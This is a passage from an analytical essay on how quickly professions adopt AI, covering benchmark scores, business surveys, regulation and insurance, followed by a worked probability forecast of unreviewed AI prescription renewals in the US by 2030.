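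Ordinary work also changes slowly, in their view, because organisations have to reorganise. Electric motors did little for American productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station. AI may also speed up a step that wasn't causing the delay. For example, a lawyer who uses it to draft a claim in ten minutes still waits months for a hearing.

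Caution can also be sensible. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman, which finds that gradual adoption is best when a technology might cause serious damage and nobody knows how likely that is, because early use reveals the risk before everyone depends on the technology.

Bengio and colleagues allow three to five years for health-care AI to spread, which fits this view. But the two sources aren't independent, because Narayanan advised Bengio's group and Kapoor was one of its writers. AI researchers also seem to expect a long lag. In a survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is hard to rely on, because the later date had moved by 48 years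 since the previous survey.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that "normal" is an odd word for a future in which, as Narayanan seems to describe it, chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many readers find their general thesis almost tautological, but their prediction about high-consequence tasks is more specific and could turn out to be wrong.

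### Why general models might be different

One argument for expecting faster adoption is that cost and integration, which held back mortgage software for years, are smaller obstacles for general models. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 and needed specially formatted data, whereas a general model reads ordinary documents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) prices the model at $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $30 per million written. At those rates, reading a 100-page contract of perhaps 60,000 tokens and writing a 4,000-token summary would cost about 42 cents.

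Professionals can also use a general model without waiting for their employer to buy anything, and customers can ask it questions instead of paying a professional. Robo-advisers had to spend heavily to find each customer, whereas chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users.

The most ambitious argument is that agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, could remove some of the friction as well as do the task. Connecting databases, writing policies, training staff and preparing evidence for a regulator all take skilled labour. If agents can do that labour, a forecast that treats friction as fixed will underestimate how quickly adoption will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important barriers lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn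 to improve themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter also contains some evidence that these frictions may be weaker for general AI models. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then started choosing such a model automatically when a question seemed to need one, and use rose sharply. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, the low figure shows that people don't necessarily adopt a model when it becomes available. The later rise suggests that a software company can sometimes remove a barrier for all its users at once.

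### Scores on professional tasks

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) tests models on real work from 44 occupations in nine sectors, using tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Graders compare each model's work with a human expert's. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47% of the comparisons, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3%.

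GDPval gives the model a clear brief and all the material it needs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that the models tested in 2025 did worse in occupations that depend on relationships built over time, or on working out what a client really wants. The score also doesn't show how bad the losing answers are, which matters more for a treatment plan than for a slide deck because a weak treatment plan can kill someone.

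Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects are worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Few of these projects resemble medicine or law, so the gap between 84.9% and 6.3% partly reflects different kinds of work. It still suggests that doing a well-described task is much easier than delivering a finished job.

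Newer models haven't closed the gap in reliability. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on questions about professional documents. The model met every criterion in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the firm's own version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Astra's work in about 44% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took far fewer steps per task, which may explain the lower score.

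Banks and hospitals have good reason to insist on checking such output, so some of today's apparent friction is still a lack of capability. Review is also the main expense. A $300-an-hour lawyer who spends an hour checking that 42-cent contract summary costs about 700 times as much as the model.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Official surveys suggest that firms are not adopting general models unusually fast, as they should be if low integration costs made a large difference. The US figures in this table come from Census Bureau surveys cited by Yang Yu and colleagues, who produced the S&P 500 figure themselves. The British figure comes from Sayed (2026), in *AI Adoption Plan*, a report for the UK government.

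| Group | What counts as adoption | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% | April 2026 |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees | AI in any business function | 35.3% | March 2026 |
| US information businesses | AI in any business function | 45% | March 2026 |
| UK professional and business services firms | Any use of AI | 43.4% | December 2025 |
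| S&P 500 companies | AI in production or deeply integrated | 21% | 2025 |

The Census Bureau changed its question from AI used "in the production of goods and services" to AI used in any business function, so the US figure's apparent doubling in six months, from 10% in October 2025, is not a like-for-like comparison. Under the old wording, the share rose from about 6% to 10% in the year to October 2025. With a ceiling of 100%, that is a speed of about 0.55 on the logistic curve. Among UK professional and business services firms, the share rose from 31.4% to 43.4% during 2025, a speed of about 0.52.

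Both speeds are roughly half Griliches's reference speed of 1.00 for hybrid corn and about a third of the speed at which lawyers took up general AI tools in 8am's surveys. A lower ceiling would raise the estimate. If use among the UK firms levels off at 60%, their speed is 0.87, still slower than corn.

Yang Yu and her colleagues applied a stricter standard to the largest American companies. They took every paragraph about AI from each company's annual filing and had a language model score it from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). Companies face penalties for misleading investors in these filings, which should limit exaggeration. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from 5% for the two groups together in 2022. Technology companies accounted for much of the increase. They made up two-thirds of the high scorers according to one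 figure in the paper, but another figure implies fewer than half, so the share of companies in other industries scoring 4 or 5 was between 8% and 14%.

The filings are weak evidence about assisted use, because a company whose staff all draft with chatbots could still score 1 if it doesn't tell investors. But the filings are reasonable evidence that few large companies outside technology had rebuilt their operations around AI by 2025. Sayed found something similar in Britain, where 70% of professional and business services firms reported limited progress in redesigning their processes.

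Anthropic's comparison of possible and observed use helps separate licensing from other causes, because the gap is wide even in computing. Computer programmers, the most exposed occupation, had an observed share of only 75%. They don't need a licence, so something else must explain most of their gap. Fortune (2026) describes a similar gap in legal, business and financial work. Anthropic lists legal constraints and the limits of the models among the possible reasons, but doesn't measure how much each contributes.

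### Use without the employer's approval

Business surveys probably miss a lot of what employees do, including their use of AI tools that their employer hasn't approved (shadow AI). For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Such organisations have strict legal duties to manage risk and report security incidents.

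Managers at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools at work, as common. One manager guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it, and another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. Staff often kept using unapproved tools after their employer provided an official one. The exception was an organisation that had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

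These are managers' impressions rather than measurements, and the study didn't cover health care or finance. The study does show that strict regulation of an organisation needn't stop its staff from using AI, which matches survey findings on lawyers. Sayed also reports that employees of UK professional firms often use AI outside formal systems. She calls the main barrier cultural, because adopting AI can feel threatening to people who sell their expertise. That seems truer of firms than of their staff, who are evidently using AI anyway.

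The Australian managers described people asking a chatbot for help and then deciding what to do with the answer. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no evidence of AI agents acting alone or of AI in safety-critical roles. This is to be expected, because an employee can paste a report into a chatbot on their own phone, but software that opens a valve or pays a claim needs access to the employer's systems, which somebody has to grant.

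### Customers who go around the profession

Customers can bypass a professional wherever the law lets them act for themselves. People may file their own taxes, argue their own court cases and choose their own investments, so a chatbot's advice can replace a professional's without anyone's permission. But they can't write their own prescriptions or approve their own mortgages, so in those cases a chatbot can only help them prepare for someone else's decision.

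Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that requests to Claude about tax surge around filing deadlines. The surge is only a hint that people are bypassing accountants, because some of the requests must come from accountants, who are also busy then. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, but that figure doesn't show how many would otherwise have paid for advice.

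This could make adoption hard to see. If a million people ask a chatbot about a pension instead of visiting an adviser, the advisers' own adoption figures won't change, and a forecast of AI use inside the profession will miss the shift. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with model portfolios, which spread outside the market Kearney had tried to forecast.

### Whether agents can deploy themselves

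OpenAI's own offices are an example of what agents might do for deployment. Its finance team used its coding agent, Codex, to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. Its communications team used GPT-5.5 to test an agent that answers low-risk speaking requests and sends the rest to a person. More than 85% of the company used Codex every week in April 2026. OpenAI is an especially easy setting for adoption, since its staff know the tool well and the company wants to sell it.

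A hospital or bank could use the same abilities to connect old databases or draft compliance documents. How much sooner a tool is adopted as a result depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a medical tool takes 36 months to reach patients: six to connect it to hospital records, six to prepare documents, 12 to follow patients in a trial, and 12 for regulators and insurers to decide. If agents cut the time for the first two steps by 90%, the total falls to about 25 months. That is a useful saving, but the trial still has to follow patients for a year.

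Regulators could also use AI to review applications faster, but a life insurer would still have to wait just as long to find out whether it had misjudged its customers. Nor can an AI agent take over liability, because a court needs a person or a company to pay, and a licensing board needs someone whose licence it can remove.

### Rules that have loosened and tightened

Governments have loosened some rules since 2025. In February 2026 Britain began allowing most automated decisions with safeguards. Utah let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, and some tools can now offer a single recommendation without device review if the doctor can check the reasoning. The UK government also appointed two bankers, Rees and Dhawan, to plan faster adoption in finance. *AI Adoption Plan* sets out their recommendations. Their employers,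 Starling Bank and Lloyds, stand to benefit.

In therapy, by contrast, some states have restricted AI. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may use it for notes and scheduling, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a law the same year that bars companies from claiming their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah took a milder approach, requiring mental health chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine.

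The Illinois law is aimed at services offered as therapy. How it applies when someone confides in a general chatbot is less clear, and a state can't easily prevent people from doing that. The law may therefore keep AI therapy products off the market while people get something similar from chatbots that aren't offered as therapy.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has required health insurers to have a licensed professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may still use AI to prepare the decision. Like Illinois, California allows AI to assist but makes a person responsible for the outcome.

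### Trust in AI for health and money

People don't seem to need much trust in a chatbot to use it. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, about one in six American adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month. Most adults, including most of those who used AI, weren't confident that health information from chatbots was accurate. By contrast, far more people were interested in robo-advice than signed up for it.

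People don't need much confidence in a chatbot to ask it a question, though. They can doubt the answer and still find it useful before a doctor's appointment. Letting a general model move $50,000 of their savings requires more confidence, and it is much less clear whether they will do it.

Doctors make a similar distinction. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current use may well be higher. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think using chatbots for second opinions is reckless, because even an unreliable tool can help a doctor catch an error.

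### Whether insurers will cover AI errors

Insurance could turn an uncertain liability into a predictable expense, but some in the industry have written exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims for injury or damage. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. Depending on the wording, this exclusion could deny cover even to a lawyer who uses AI only for drafting.

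Other companies see a market in insuring against AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering this cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses how well a system performs, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls. For example, it might pay out if a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when tested but only 85% a year later.

Insurers are nervous partly because the same model can fail for everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $1 million, and will rarely pay more than twice that. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the expected cost is still $1 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million and has to charge enough to survive that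 loss.

Human review makes a joint failure less likely, as long as the reviewers really check the work. This gives insurers a reason to charge less for assisted use, or to refuse to cover any other use. It is unclear how many policies now contain the exclusions, so their effect on adoption is still mostly a prediction.

### Assisted use

For individual professionals, most of the old frictions are now weak. The tools are cheap and need no installation, and the rules usually allow them if a licensed person takes responsibility. Most lawyers had tried AI within about three years, so a forecast that licensing alone would delay this kind of use by a decade would already be wrong.

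Organisations, by contrast, appear to be adopting AI more slowly than farmers adopted hybrid corn, and vetting, redesigning work and reviewing output all still take time. Individuals can also use AI frequently but for very little of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share will have risen since then, but the study shows that the number of users can greatly overstate how much work they do with AI. Agents could narrow that gap if they reduce the time spent on each review, so review time is a better measure to track than the number of people with an account.

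### Unassisted decisions

There is much less evidence that general models have changed how quickly unassisted AI decisions are adopted. Employees can't introduce them secretly, and customers can't authorise them where the law requires a licensed professional. Illinois and California have both added requirements for human judgment, and insurers have reason to want it too. The case for slow adoption is stronger here, especially in medicine.

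High stakes don't always slow adoption, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. A mortgage is the largest debt most people ever take on, and software was approving large numbers of them by 2002. Most of Upstart's loans also involve no human intervention by the company. Lenders and investors can spread their losses and learn about mistakes within a few years, and those conditions predict whether software will decide without human help better than the stakes do.

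A general model doesn't create such conditions just by being more capable. It could make errors rare enough that a company would accept liability for them, as the maker of the eye-screening software did. The company would still need permission, a record of results and enough customers, and Doctronic hasn't yet found enough customers.

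## How to make and score an adoption forecast

Doctronic may attract more customers once doctors stop checking every renewal, and other states may copy Utah. A forecaster can ask a question with a definite answer: by the end of 2030, will software decide more than 10% of US renewals of long-term prescriptions with no clinician reviewing the case? After defining the question, the forecaster starts from what happened in similar cases, adjusts for the obstacles particular to prescriptions, and then revises and scores the forecast. With illustrative inputs, this procedure gives a probability of about 8%.

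### Defining the question

The denominator is every renewal of a long-term prescription in the United States between October and December 2030. A renewal is a new authorisation after the old one has run out. Pharmacies also dispense, often automatically, refills that a doctor has already authorised, and a careless definition could count those as decisions by software. "Long-term" needs a cut-off, such as the patient having taken the medicine for at least 90 days.

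The numerator is the number of renewals that take effect without any clinician reviewing the patient's case, before or after. A pharmacist's usual check when dispensing doesn't count as a review, because otherwise no renewal could qualify. The contract for Utah's pilot includes a stage when a doctor checks every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. Those renewals don't count, but they are easy to include by mistake if a description of the pilot omits that stage. The University of Illinois's summary of a paper on the pilot does so, describing the AI as working without human oversight of individual renewals once a physician has overseen the first 250.

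The forecaster will also have to decide whether other products count. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its AI, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their own clinician, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). If the AI started renewing prescriptions within such limits, the simplest rule would be to exclude those renewals, because a clinician would have set the limits for each patient.

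Choosing a data source is the hardest part, because nobody seems to publish a national count of renewals, let alone of AI renewals. The question could name Surescripts, the prescription database that Doctronic's software consults, or a sample of pharmacy records. It should also name someone to decide the answer if neither source is available. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP survey of AI experts, did this for a question about AI at work. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a Federal Reserve study or a similar one chosen by an expert panel.

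Wording matters even when the data are good. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. But someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, however likely they think slow progress is. The institute revised its report after a reader pointed out the error, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

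### A starting estimate from earlier cases

A reference class is the set of past cases used to set a starting estimate. Doctronic's service opened in December 2025, so by the end of 2030 AI renewals will have had five years. Four of the earlier cases had at least that long and involved software that could decide alone:

| Case | Start | Share handled by software about five years later | Over 10%? |
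|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage underwriting | 1995 | Probably over 28% of Freddie Mac's purchases | Yes |
| Robo-advice | About 2010 | About 0.5% of US investable assets | No |
| Life insurance | About 2012 | Unknown, but only 11–12% of applications by 2024 | Probably not |
| Eye screening | 2018 | 2.2% of eye imaging for diabetic patients | No |

One case in four gives a starting estimate of 25%, but with so few cases, a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 60% could easily have produced this result. The table also overstates the prospects for prescriptions in one respect, because all four products were legal nationwide when they started, whereas AI renewals without a clinician still need a special waiver. The 25% is therefore better read as the chance of reaching 10% once the law allows such renewals.

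Planners of large construction projects use the same method. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that passenger forecasts for new railways were on average about twice the actual figures. A planner who knows this can halve the next forecast without finding out what is wrong with it. However, a forecaster of AI in medicine doesn't have dozens of similar projects to compare, as rail planners do.

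Driverless cars are another possible comparison, because they also need official permission and can kill people. The World Economic Forum (2025) says that predictions of when they would be deployed have tended to be too optimistic. This is a reason to distrust company timetables, but it doesn't give a rate for the table.

### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Studies of technology forecasts report very different success rates, partly because they score different things. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and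 protection.

Those are good scores, but a forecast counted as entirely true if anyone had demonstrated the technology in a working system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. By that standard, a forecast of AI prescription renewals has already come true. Kott and Perconti chose not to score adoption, because it also depends on markets and competition. Their result is evidence that people can foresee what software will be able to do, which is the easier part of forecasting adoption.

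They also summarise earlier studies that used a stricter test. Fye and colleagues (2013) looked at forecasts that named a year for a technological event, and counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For a five-year forecast, that is 18 months either way. About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

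One study, Halal (2013), checked forecasts of when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reported average errors of +3 and −1 years for forecasts made ten years ahead. Those errors are small, but the project apparently relied on expert opinion rather than usage figures to decide when a technology had reached 30%. People in an industry can disagree widely about current adoption, as the mortgage and robo-advice figures show.

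Extending a trend by formula has not been tested much either. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, examined the full text of 327 articles and kept only the 25 that described their method and data and tested their forecasts on data held back from the fitting. Anyone who fits a curve to early adoption figures should run the same test, although two or three years of data leave little to hold back.

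### Who must permit, pay and bear the loss

Either the states or Congress could make AI renewals legal for enough patients. Suppose states with a quarter of the US population permit unreviewed AI renewals by 2028. AI would then need to handle 40% of renewals in those states to reach 10% nationally.

The states that have shown interest so far (Utah, Texas, Arizona, Wyoming, Idaho, Iowa, Connecticut and Delaware) are too small. Together they have about 16% of the population, and more than half of those people live in Texas. Manatt Health reports that the bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created a licence for AI providers and a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, but both legislatures finished their 2026 sessions without passing them. By mid-2026 there was no public report of anyone using Texas's AI sandbox. Connecticut's officials have until January 2028 just to submit a plan for a sandbox,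 although the plan must consider whether states could recognise each other's approvals, which would speed up adoption.

Some states are moving in the other direction. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state laws on medical and pharmacy practice assume a licensed human issues each prescription, and that some states have passed laws to require this. Holland & Knight (2026) gives Maine and Arizona as examples of states regulating how health-care providers use AI, though Arizona's regulators have also talked to Doctronic. An illustrative probability of 0.35 for the state route's first condition is probably too high.

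The state route also depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene, because federal law technically bars AI programs from handling prescriptions too, according to the Associated Press.

Representative David Schweikert's federal bill, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber, but only where the state authorises it and the FDA has authorised the product. A law allowing AI to prescribe nationwide would have to go further. *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (Office of Rep. Schweikert, 2025) quotes a critic, Parikh, who saw no evidence that any AI in real use prescribed as well as a physician. Parikh said this before Utah's pilot, which has not yet produced such evidence. The illustrative probability for the federal route is 0.10.

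Someone must then pay for the service. In July 2026 Medicare started ACCESS, a ten-year experiment that pays organisations between $180 and $360 a year for each patient whose chronic condition they manage. The lower rate is $15 a month, enough for six minutes of a doctor who costs $150 an hour. Manatt Health expects participants to rely heavily on AI and automation for this reason. An unreviewed renewal is worth more to a clinic under a fixed payment than under a fee for each visit, because the fee gives the clinic a reason to ask the patient to come in.

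Finally, someone must bear the loss when a renewal harms a patient. State lawmakers introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in 2026, and none had passed when Manatt Health published its review. Doctronic's malpractice policy holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Saag in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*. But insuring a few hundred renewals is much easier than insuring tens of millions that all depend on the same model. The forecast uses an illustrative 0.6 for payment and liability together, on either route.

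### Estimating the ceiling before the speed

Early figures show that adoption is growing, but they seldom show where it will stop. Suppose a new underwriting system handles 5% of loans in 1995 and 22% in 1997. The 22% matches Freddie Mac's real figure for that year, and the 5% is illustrative. On the logistic curve, any ceiling K above 22% can fit both points if the speed is

r = ½ × [ln(22 / (K − 22)) − ln(5 / (K − 5))]

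If the ceiling is 85%, the speed is 0.86 and the system handles about 78% of loans in 2001. If the ceiling is 40%, the speed is 1.07 and the system handles about 40%. This table adds a ceiling of 60%, together with what Freddie Mac reported:

| Year | Ceiling 40% | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 85% | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 1998 | 31% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| 1999 | 37% | 47% | 56% | 50% |
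| 2001 | 40% | 58% | 78% | 62% |

The curve with the lowest ceiling has the fastest speed, so rapid early growth doesn't mean growth will last. Another year of data hardly helps to tell the three curves apart, since they are within seven points of each other in 1998. The usage figures that Freddie Mac's representatives gave the press were off by more than that. A ceiling of 60% fits the later record best, but nobody could have inferred it from the 1997 figures, and Freddie Mac expected 80% to 85%.

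Forecasters usually estimate the ceiling on adoption by counting who could use the product. Suppose a state permits AI prescription renewals, and 80% of long-term renewals there are for eligible medicines. In the Utah pilot's early results, the AI approved 72% of the cases it decided. If both figures held, AI could approve at most 0.80 × 0.72, or about 58%, of long-term renewals, even if every eligible patient used it.

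Many patients will not use the AI to renew prescriptions. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups. Those doctors have a medical reason, and often a financial one, to keep doing so. To reach 40% on the state route, about 70% of eligible renewals would have to go through the AI, which seems possible only if clinics and pharmacies send requests to it by default. If the whole country were open, 17% of eligible renewals would be enough to reach 10%.

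Speed is worth considering only after that. If AI decides 1% of renewals at the start of 2028 wherever the law allows it, and the ceiling is 58%, reaching 40% by the end of 2030 requires a speed of about 1.6, slightly above the 1.5 observed for Fannie Mae's mortgage software. Reaching 10% requires only about 0.8. It therefore makes sense to give the uptake condition a lower probability on the state route (0.25) than on the federal route (0.5).

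Both numbers may still be too high, given how little clinics used autonomous eye screening.

### Combining the conditions

Each route needs permission, payment with liability cover, and enough uptake:

State route: 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.0525, or about 5%

Federal route: 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%

Adding the two results is valid only if the routes are mutually exclusive, so the federal route here covers only cases where Congress acts before the states do. The total is about 8%.

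As a rough check, the chance of permission on one route or the other is 0.45, and multiplying that by the 25% from the reference class gives 11%. The chain should give a somewhat lower figure, because the state route needs 40% uptake and most of the earlier products failed to reach 10%.

The inputs are guesses, so a forecaster should change each one and see what happens to the total:

| Input | Value used | Low value → total | High value → total |
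|---|---|---|---|
| States permit it | 0.35 | 0.15 → 5% | 0.55 → 11% |
| Payment and liability cover (both routes) | 0.6 | 0.4 → 6% | 0.8 → 11% |
| 40% uptake in those states | 0.25 | 0.10 → 5% | 0.50 → 14% |
| Congress permits it | 0.10 | 0.03 → 6% | 0.20 → 11% |
| 10% uptake nationally | 0.5 | 0.25 → 7% | 0.75 → 10% |

Changing any single input leaves the forecast at "unlikely". The probability ranges from about 1% with all inputs set low to 34% with all set high. Within these ranges, uptake in states that permit AI renewals matters most, so evidence about how many patients and clinics there use them would be more useful than news about another bill in Congress.

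### Why a long chain can give too low an estimate

Each condition multiplied into a forecast lowers its probability, and it is easy to add one too many. Five conditions at 0.8 each give 33%, and ten give 11%. If some of the ten are parts of the others, the forecaster has counted the same obstacle twice.

The conditions also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI renewals prove clearly safe by 2028. If they do, the chances of state permission, payment with liability cover, and uptake are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. If they don't, the chances are 0.2, 0.47 and 0.14. Averaged over both possibilities, the inputs are still about 0.35, 0.6 and 0.25. But the chance that all three happen is

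0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.47 × 0.14 ≈ 0.10

That is twice the 5% from multiplying the averages. To avoid this mistake, forecasters have to estimate each input assuming that the earlier conditions have been met. The 0.6, for example, should be the chance of payment and liability cover given that several large states have already permitted AI renewals, which probably means the pilots went well.

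A chain also leaves out routes the forecaster didn't think of. States with half the population might permit AI renewals, and 20% uptake there would then be enough. The FDA might authorise a renewal product, and states might then change their laws to match. These omissions suggest 8% is too low, while the eye-screening record and the small size of the interested states suggest it is too high. A figure above 20% or below 2% would be hard to defend on the evidence so far.

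### What panels and prediction markets expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a forecast on a similar question, *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?* In June 2026, the median date was November 2046, with a range from May 2038 to March 2068, but only 26 people had answered. If AI reached 50% in late 2046 at a speed of 0.5, with a ceiling of 100%, it would have passed 10% about four years earlier, in 2042. The forecast covers all medicines, including new prescriptions, so AI adoption could come sooner for renewals. It is consistent with a low probability for 2030, but it is too little evidence to justify changing 8% to another low number.

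Manifold, where people bet with play money, had a stricter question, *Will FDA approve an “AI doctor” for primary care by 2025?* The AI had to take histories, order tests and prescribe without human approval, and cover more than half of ordinary primary care. In December 2024, traders put the chance at 5%. They were right to think it unlikely, since the FDA didn't clear any product with a patient-facing language model until 2026, and that product, made by UpDoc, was much narrower.

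*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has a larger panel, with 339 experts, but covers broader kinds of adoption. The median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The median member of the public expected 10%. These forecasts cover assisted use across all occupations, so AI could assist in 18% of work hours while making almost no medical decisions on its own.

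The panellists had also seen a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study that later put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A forecast of 18% is nine times the old starting figure but only a little more than four times the new one. Some panellists would presumably have given a higher forecast if they had seen the later figure.

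The same panel expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. That question is closer to one about unassisted decisions, since no person approves each turn the vehicle makes. But a ride-hailing company can put its own cars on the road once a city or state allows it, while AI renewals depend on thousands of clinics and pharmacies.

Capability has recently moved faster than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert predicted AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. AI could handle tasks of up to 1.5 hours at that success rate when the survey opened on 20 April, and Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. In the prescription chain, better models mainly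 affect uptake and the willingness of officials and insurers to accept the risk. Both also depend on evidence from real patients, so faster progress in capability does not justify raising every adoption estimate.

### Updating on new evidence

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends deciding in advance which observable events should trigger a reassessment. This stops a forecaster from treating every piece of news as confirmation. For prescriptions, useful triggers would be a large state permitting unreviewed renewals, Doctronic moving to spot checks, or Medicare paying for AI renewals.

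Bayes' rule shows how far to move. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the answer will be yes, divided by its probability if the answer will be no. Suppose that by the end of 2027 a state as large as Florida permits unreviewed AI renewals. A forecaster might give this a 60% chance if the national share will pass 10% by 2030, and a 20% chance if it won't, so the ratio is 3. If the forecaster's earlier probability was 8%, the odds were 0.087. Multiplying them by 3 gives odds of 0.261, or a probability of about 21%.

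If no such state has appeared by the end of 2027, the forecast has to fall from 8% to about 4%. The absence of the sign has a 40% chance if the answer is yes and an 80% chance if it is no, a ratio of 0.5. People often forget to lower a forecast when a sign fails to appear, because its absence doesn't make the news.

Most news should change the forecast much less. For example, doctors still review every case in Utah's acne pilot, so a pilot like that is almost equally likely whether or not unreviewed renewals become common. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise the forecast from 8% to about 9%. A forecaster also shouldn't count the same event twice, for example by raising the 0.35 for state permission and then multiplying the odds by 3.

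### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For one question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better. A forecast of 8% scores 0.0064 if the answer is no and 0.8464 if it is yes. A forecast of 21% scores 0.0441 or 0.6241. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

If a forecaster keeps the probability at 8% for a year and then at 21% for the remaining three, and the answer is no, the score averaged over time is about 0.035. That is worse than the score for staying at 8%, but it doesn't prove that the update was a mistake. The evidence may have been good, and even at 21%, "no" was still the more likely outcome.

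Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 8% can expect a score of 0.074 by forecasting 8%, compared with 0.080 by forecasting 0% and 0.091 by forecasting 21%.

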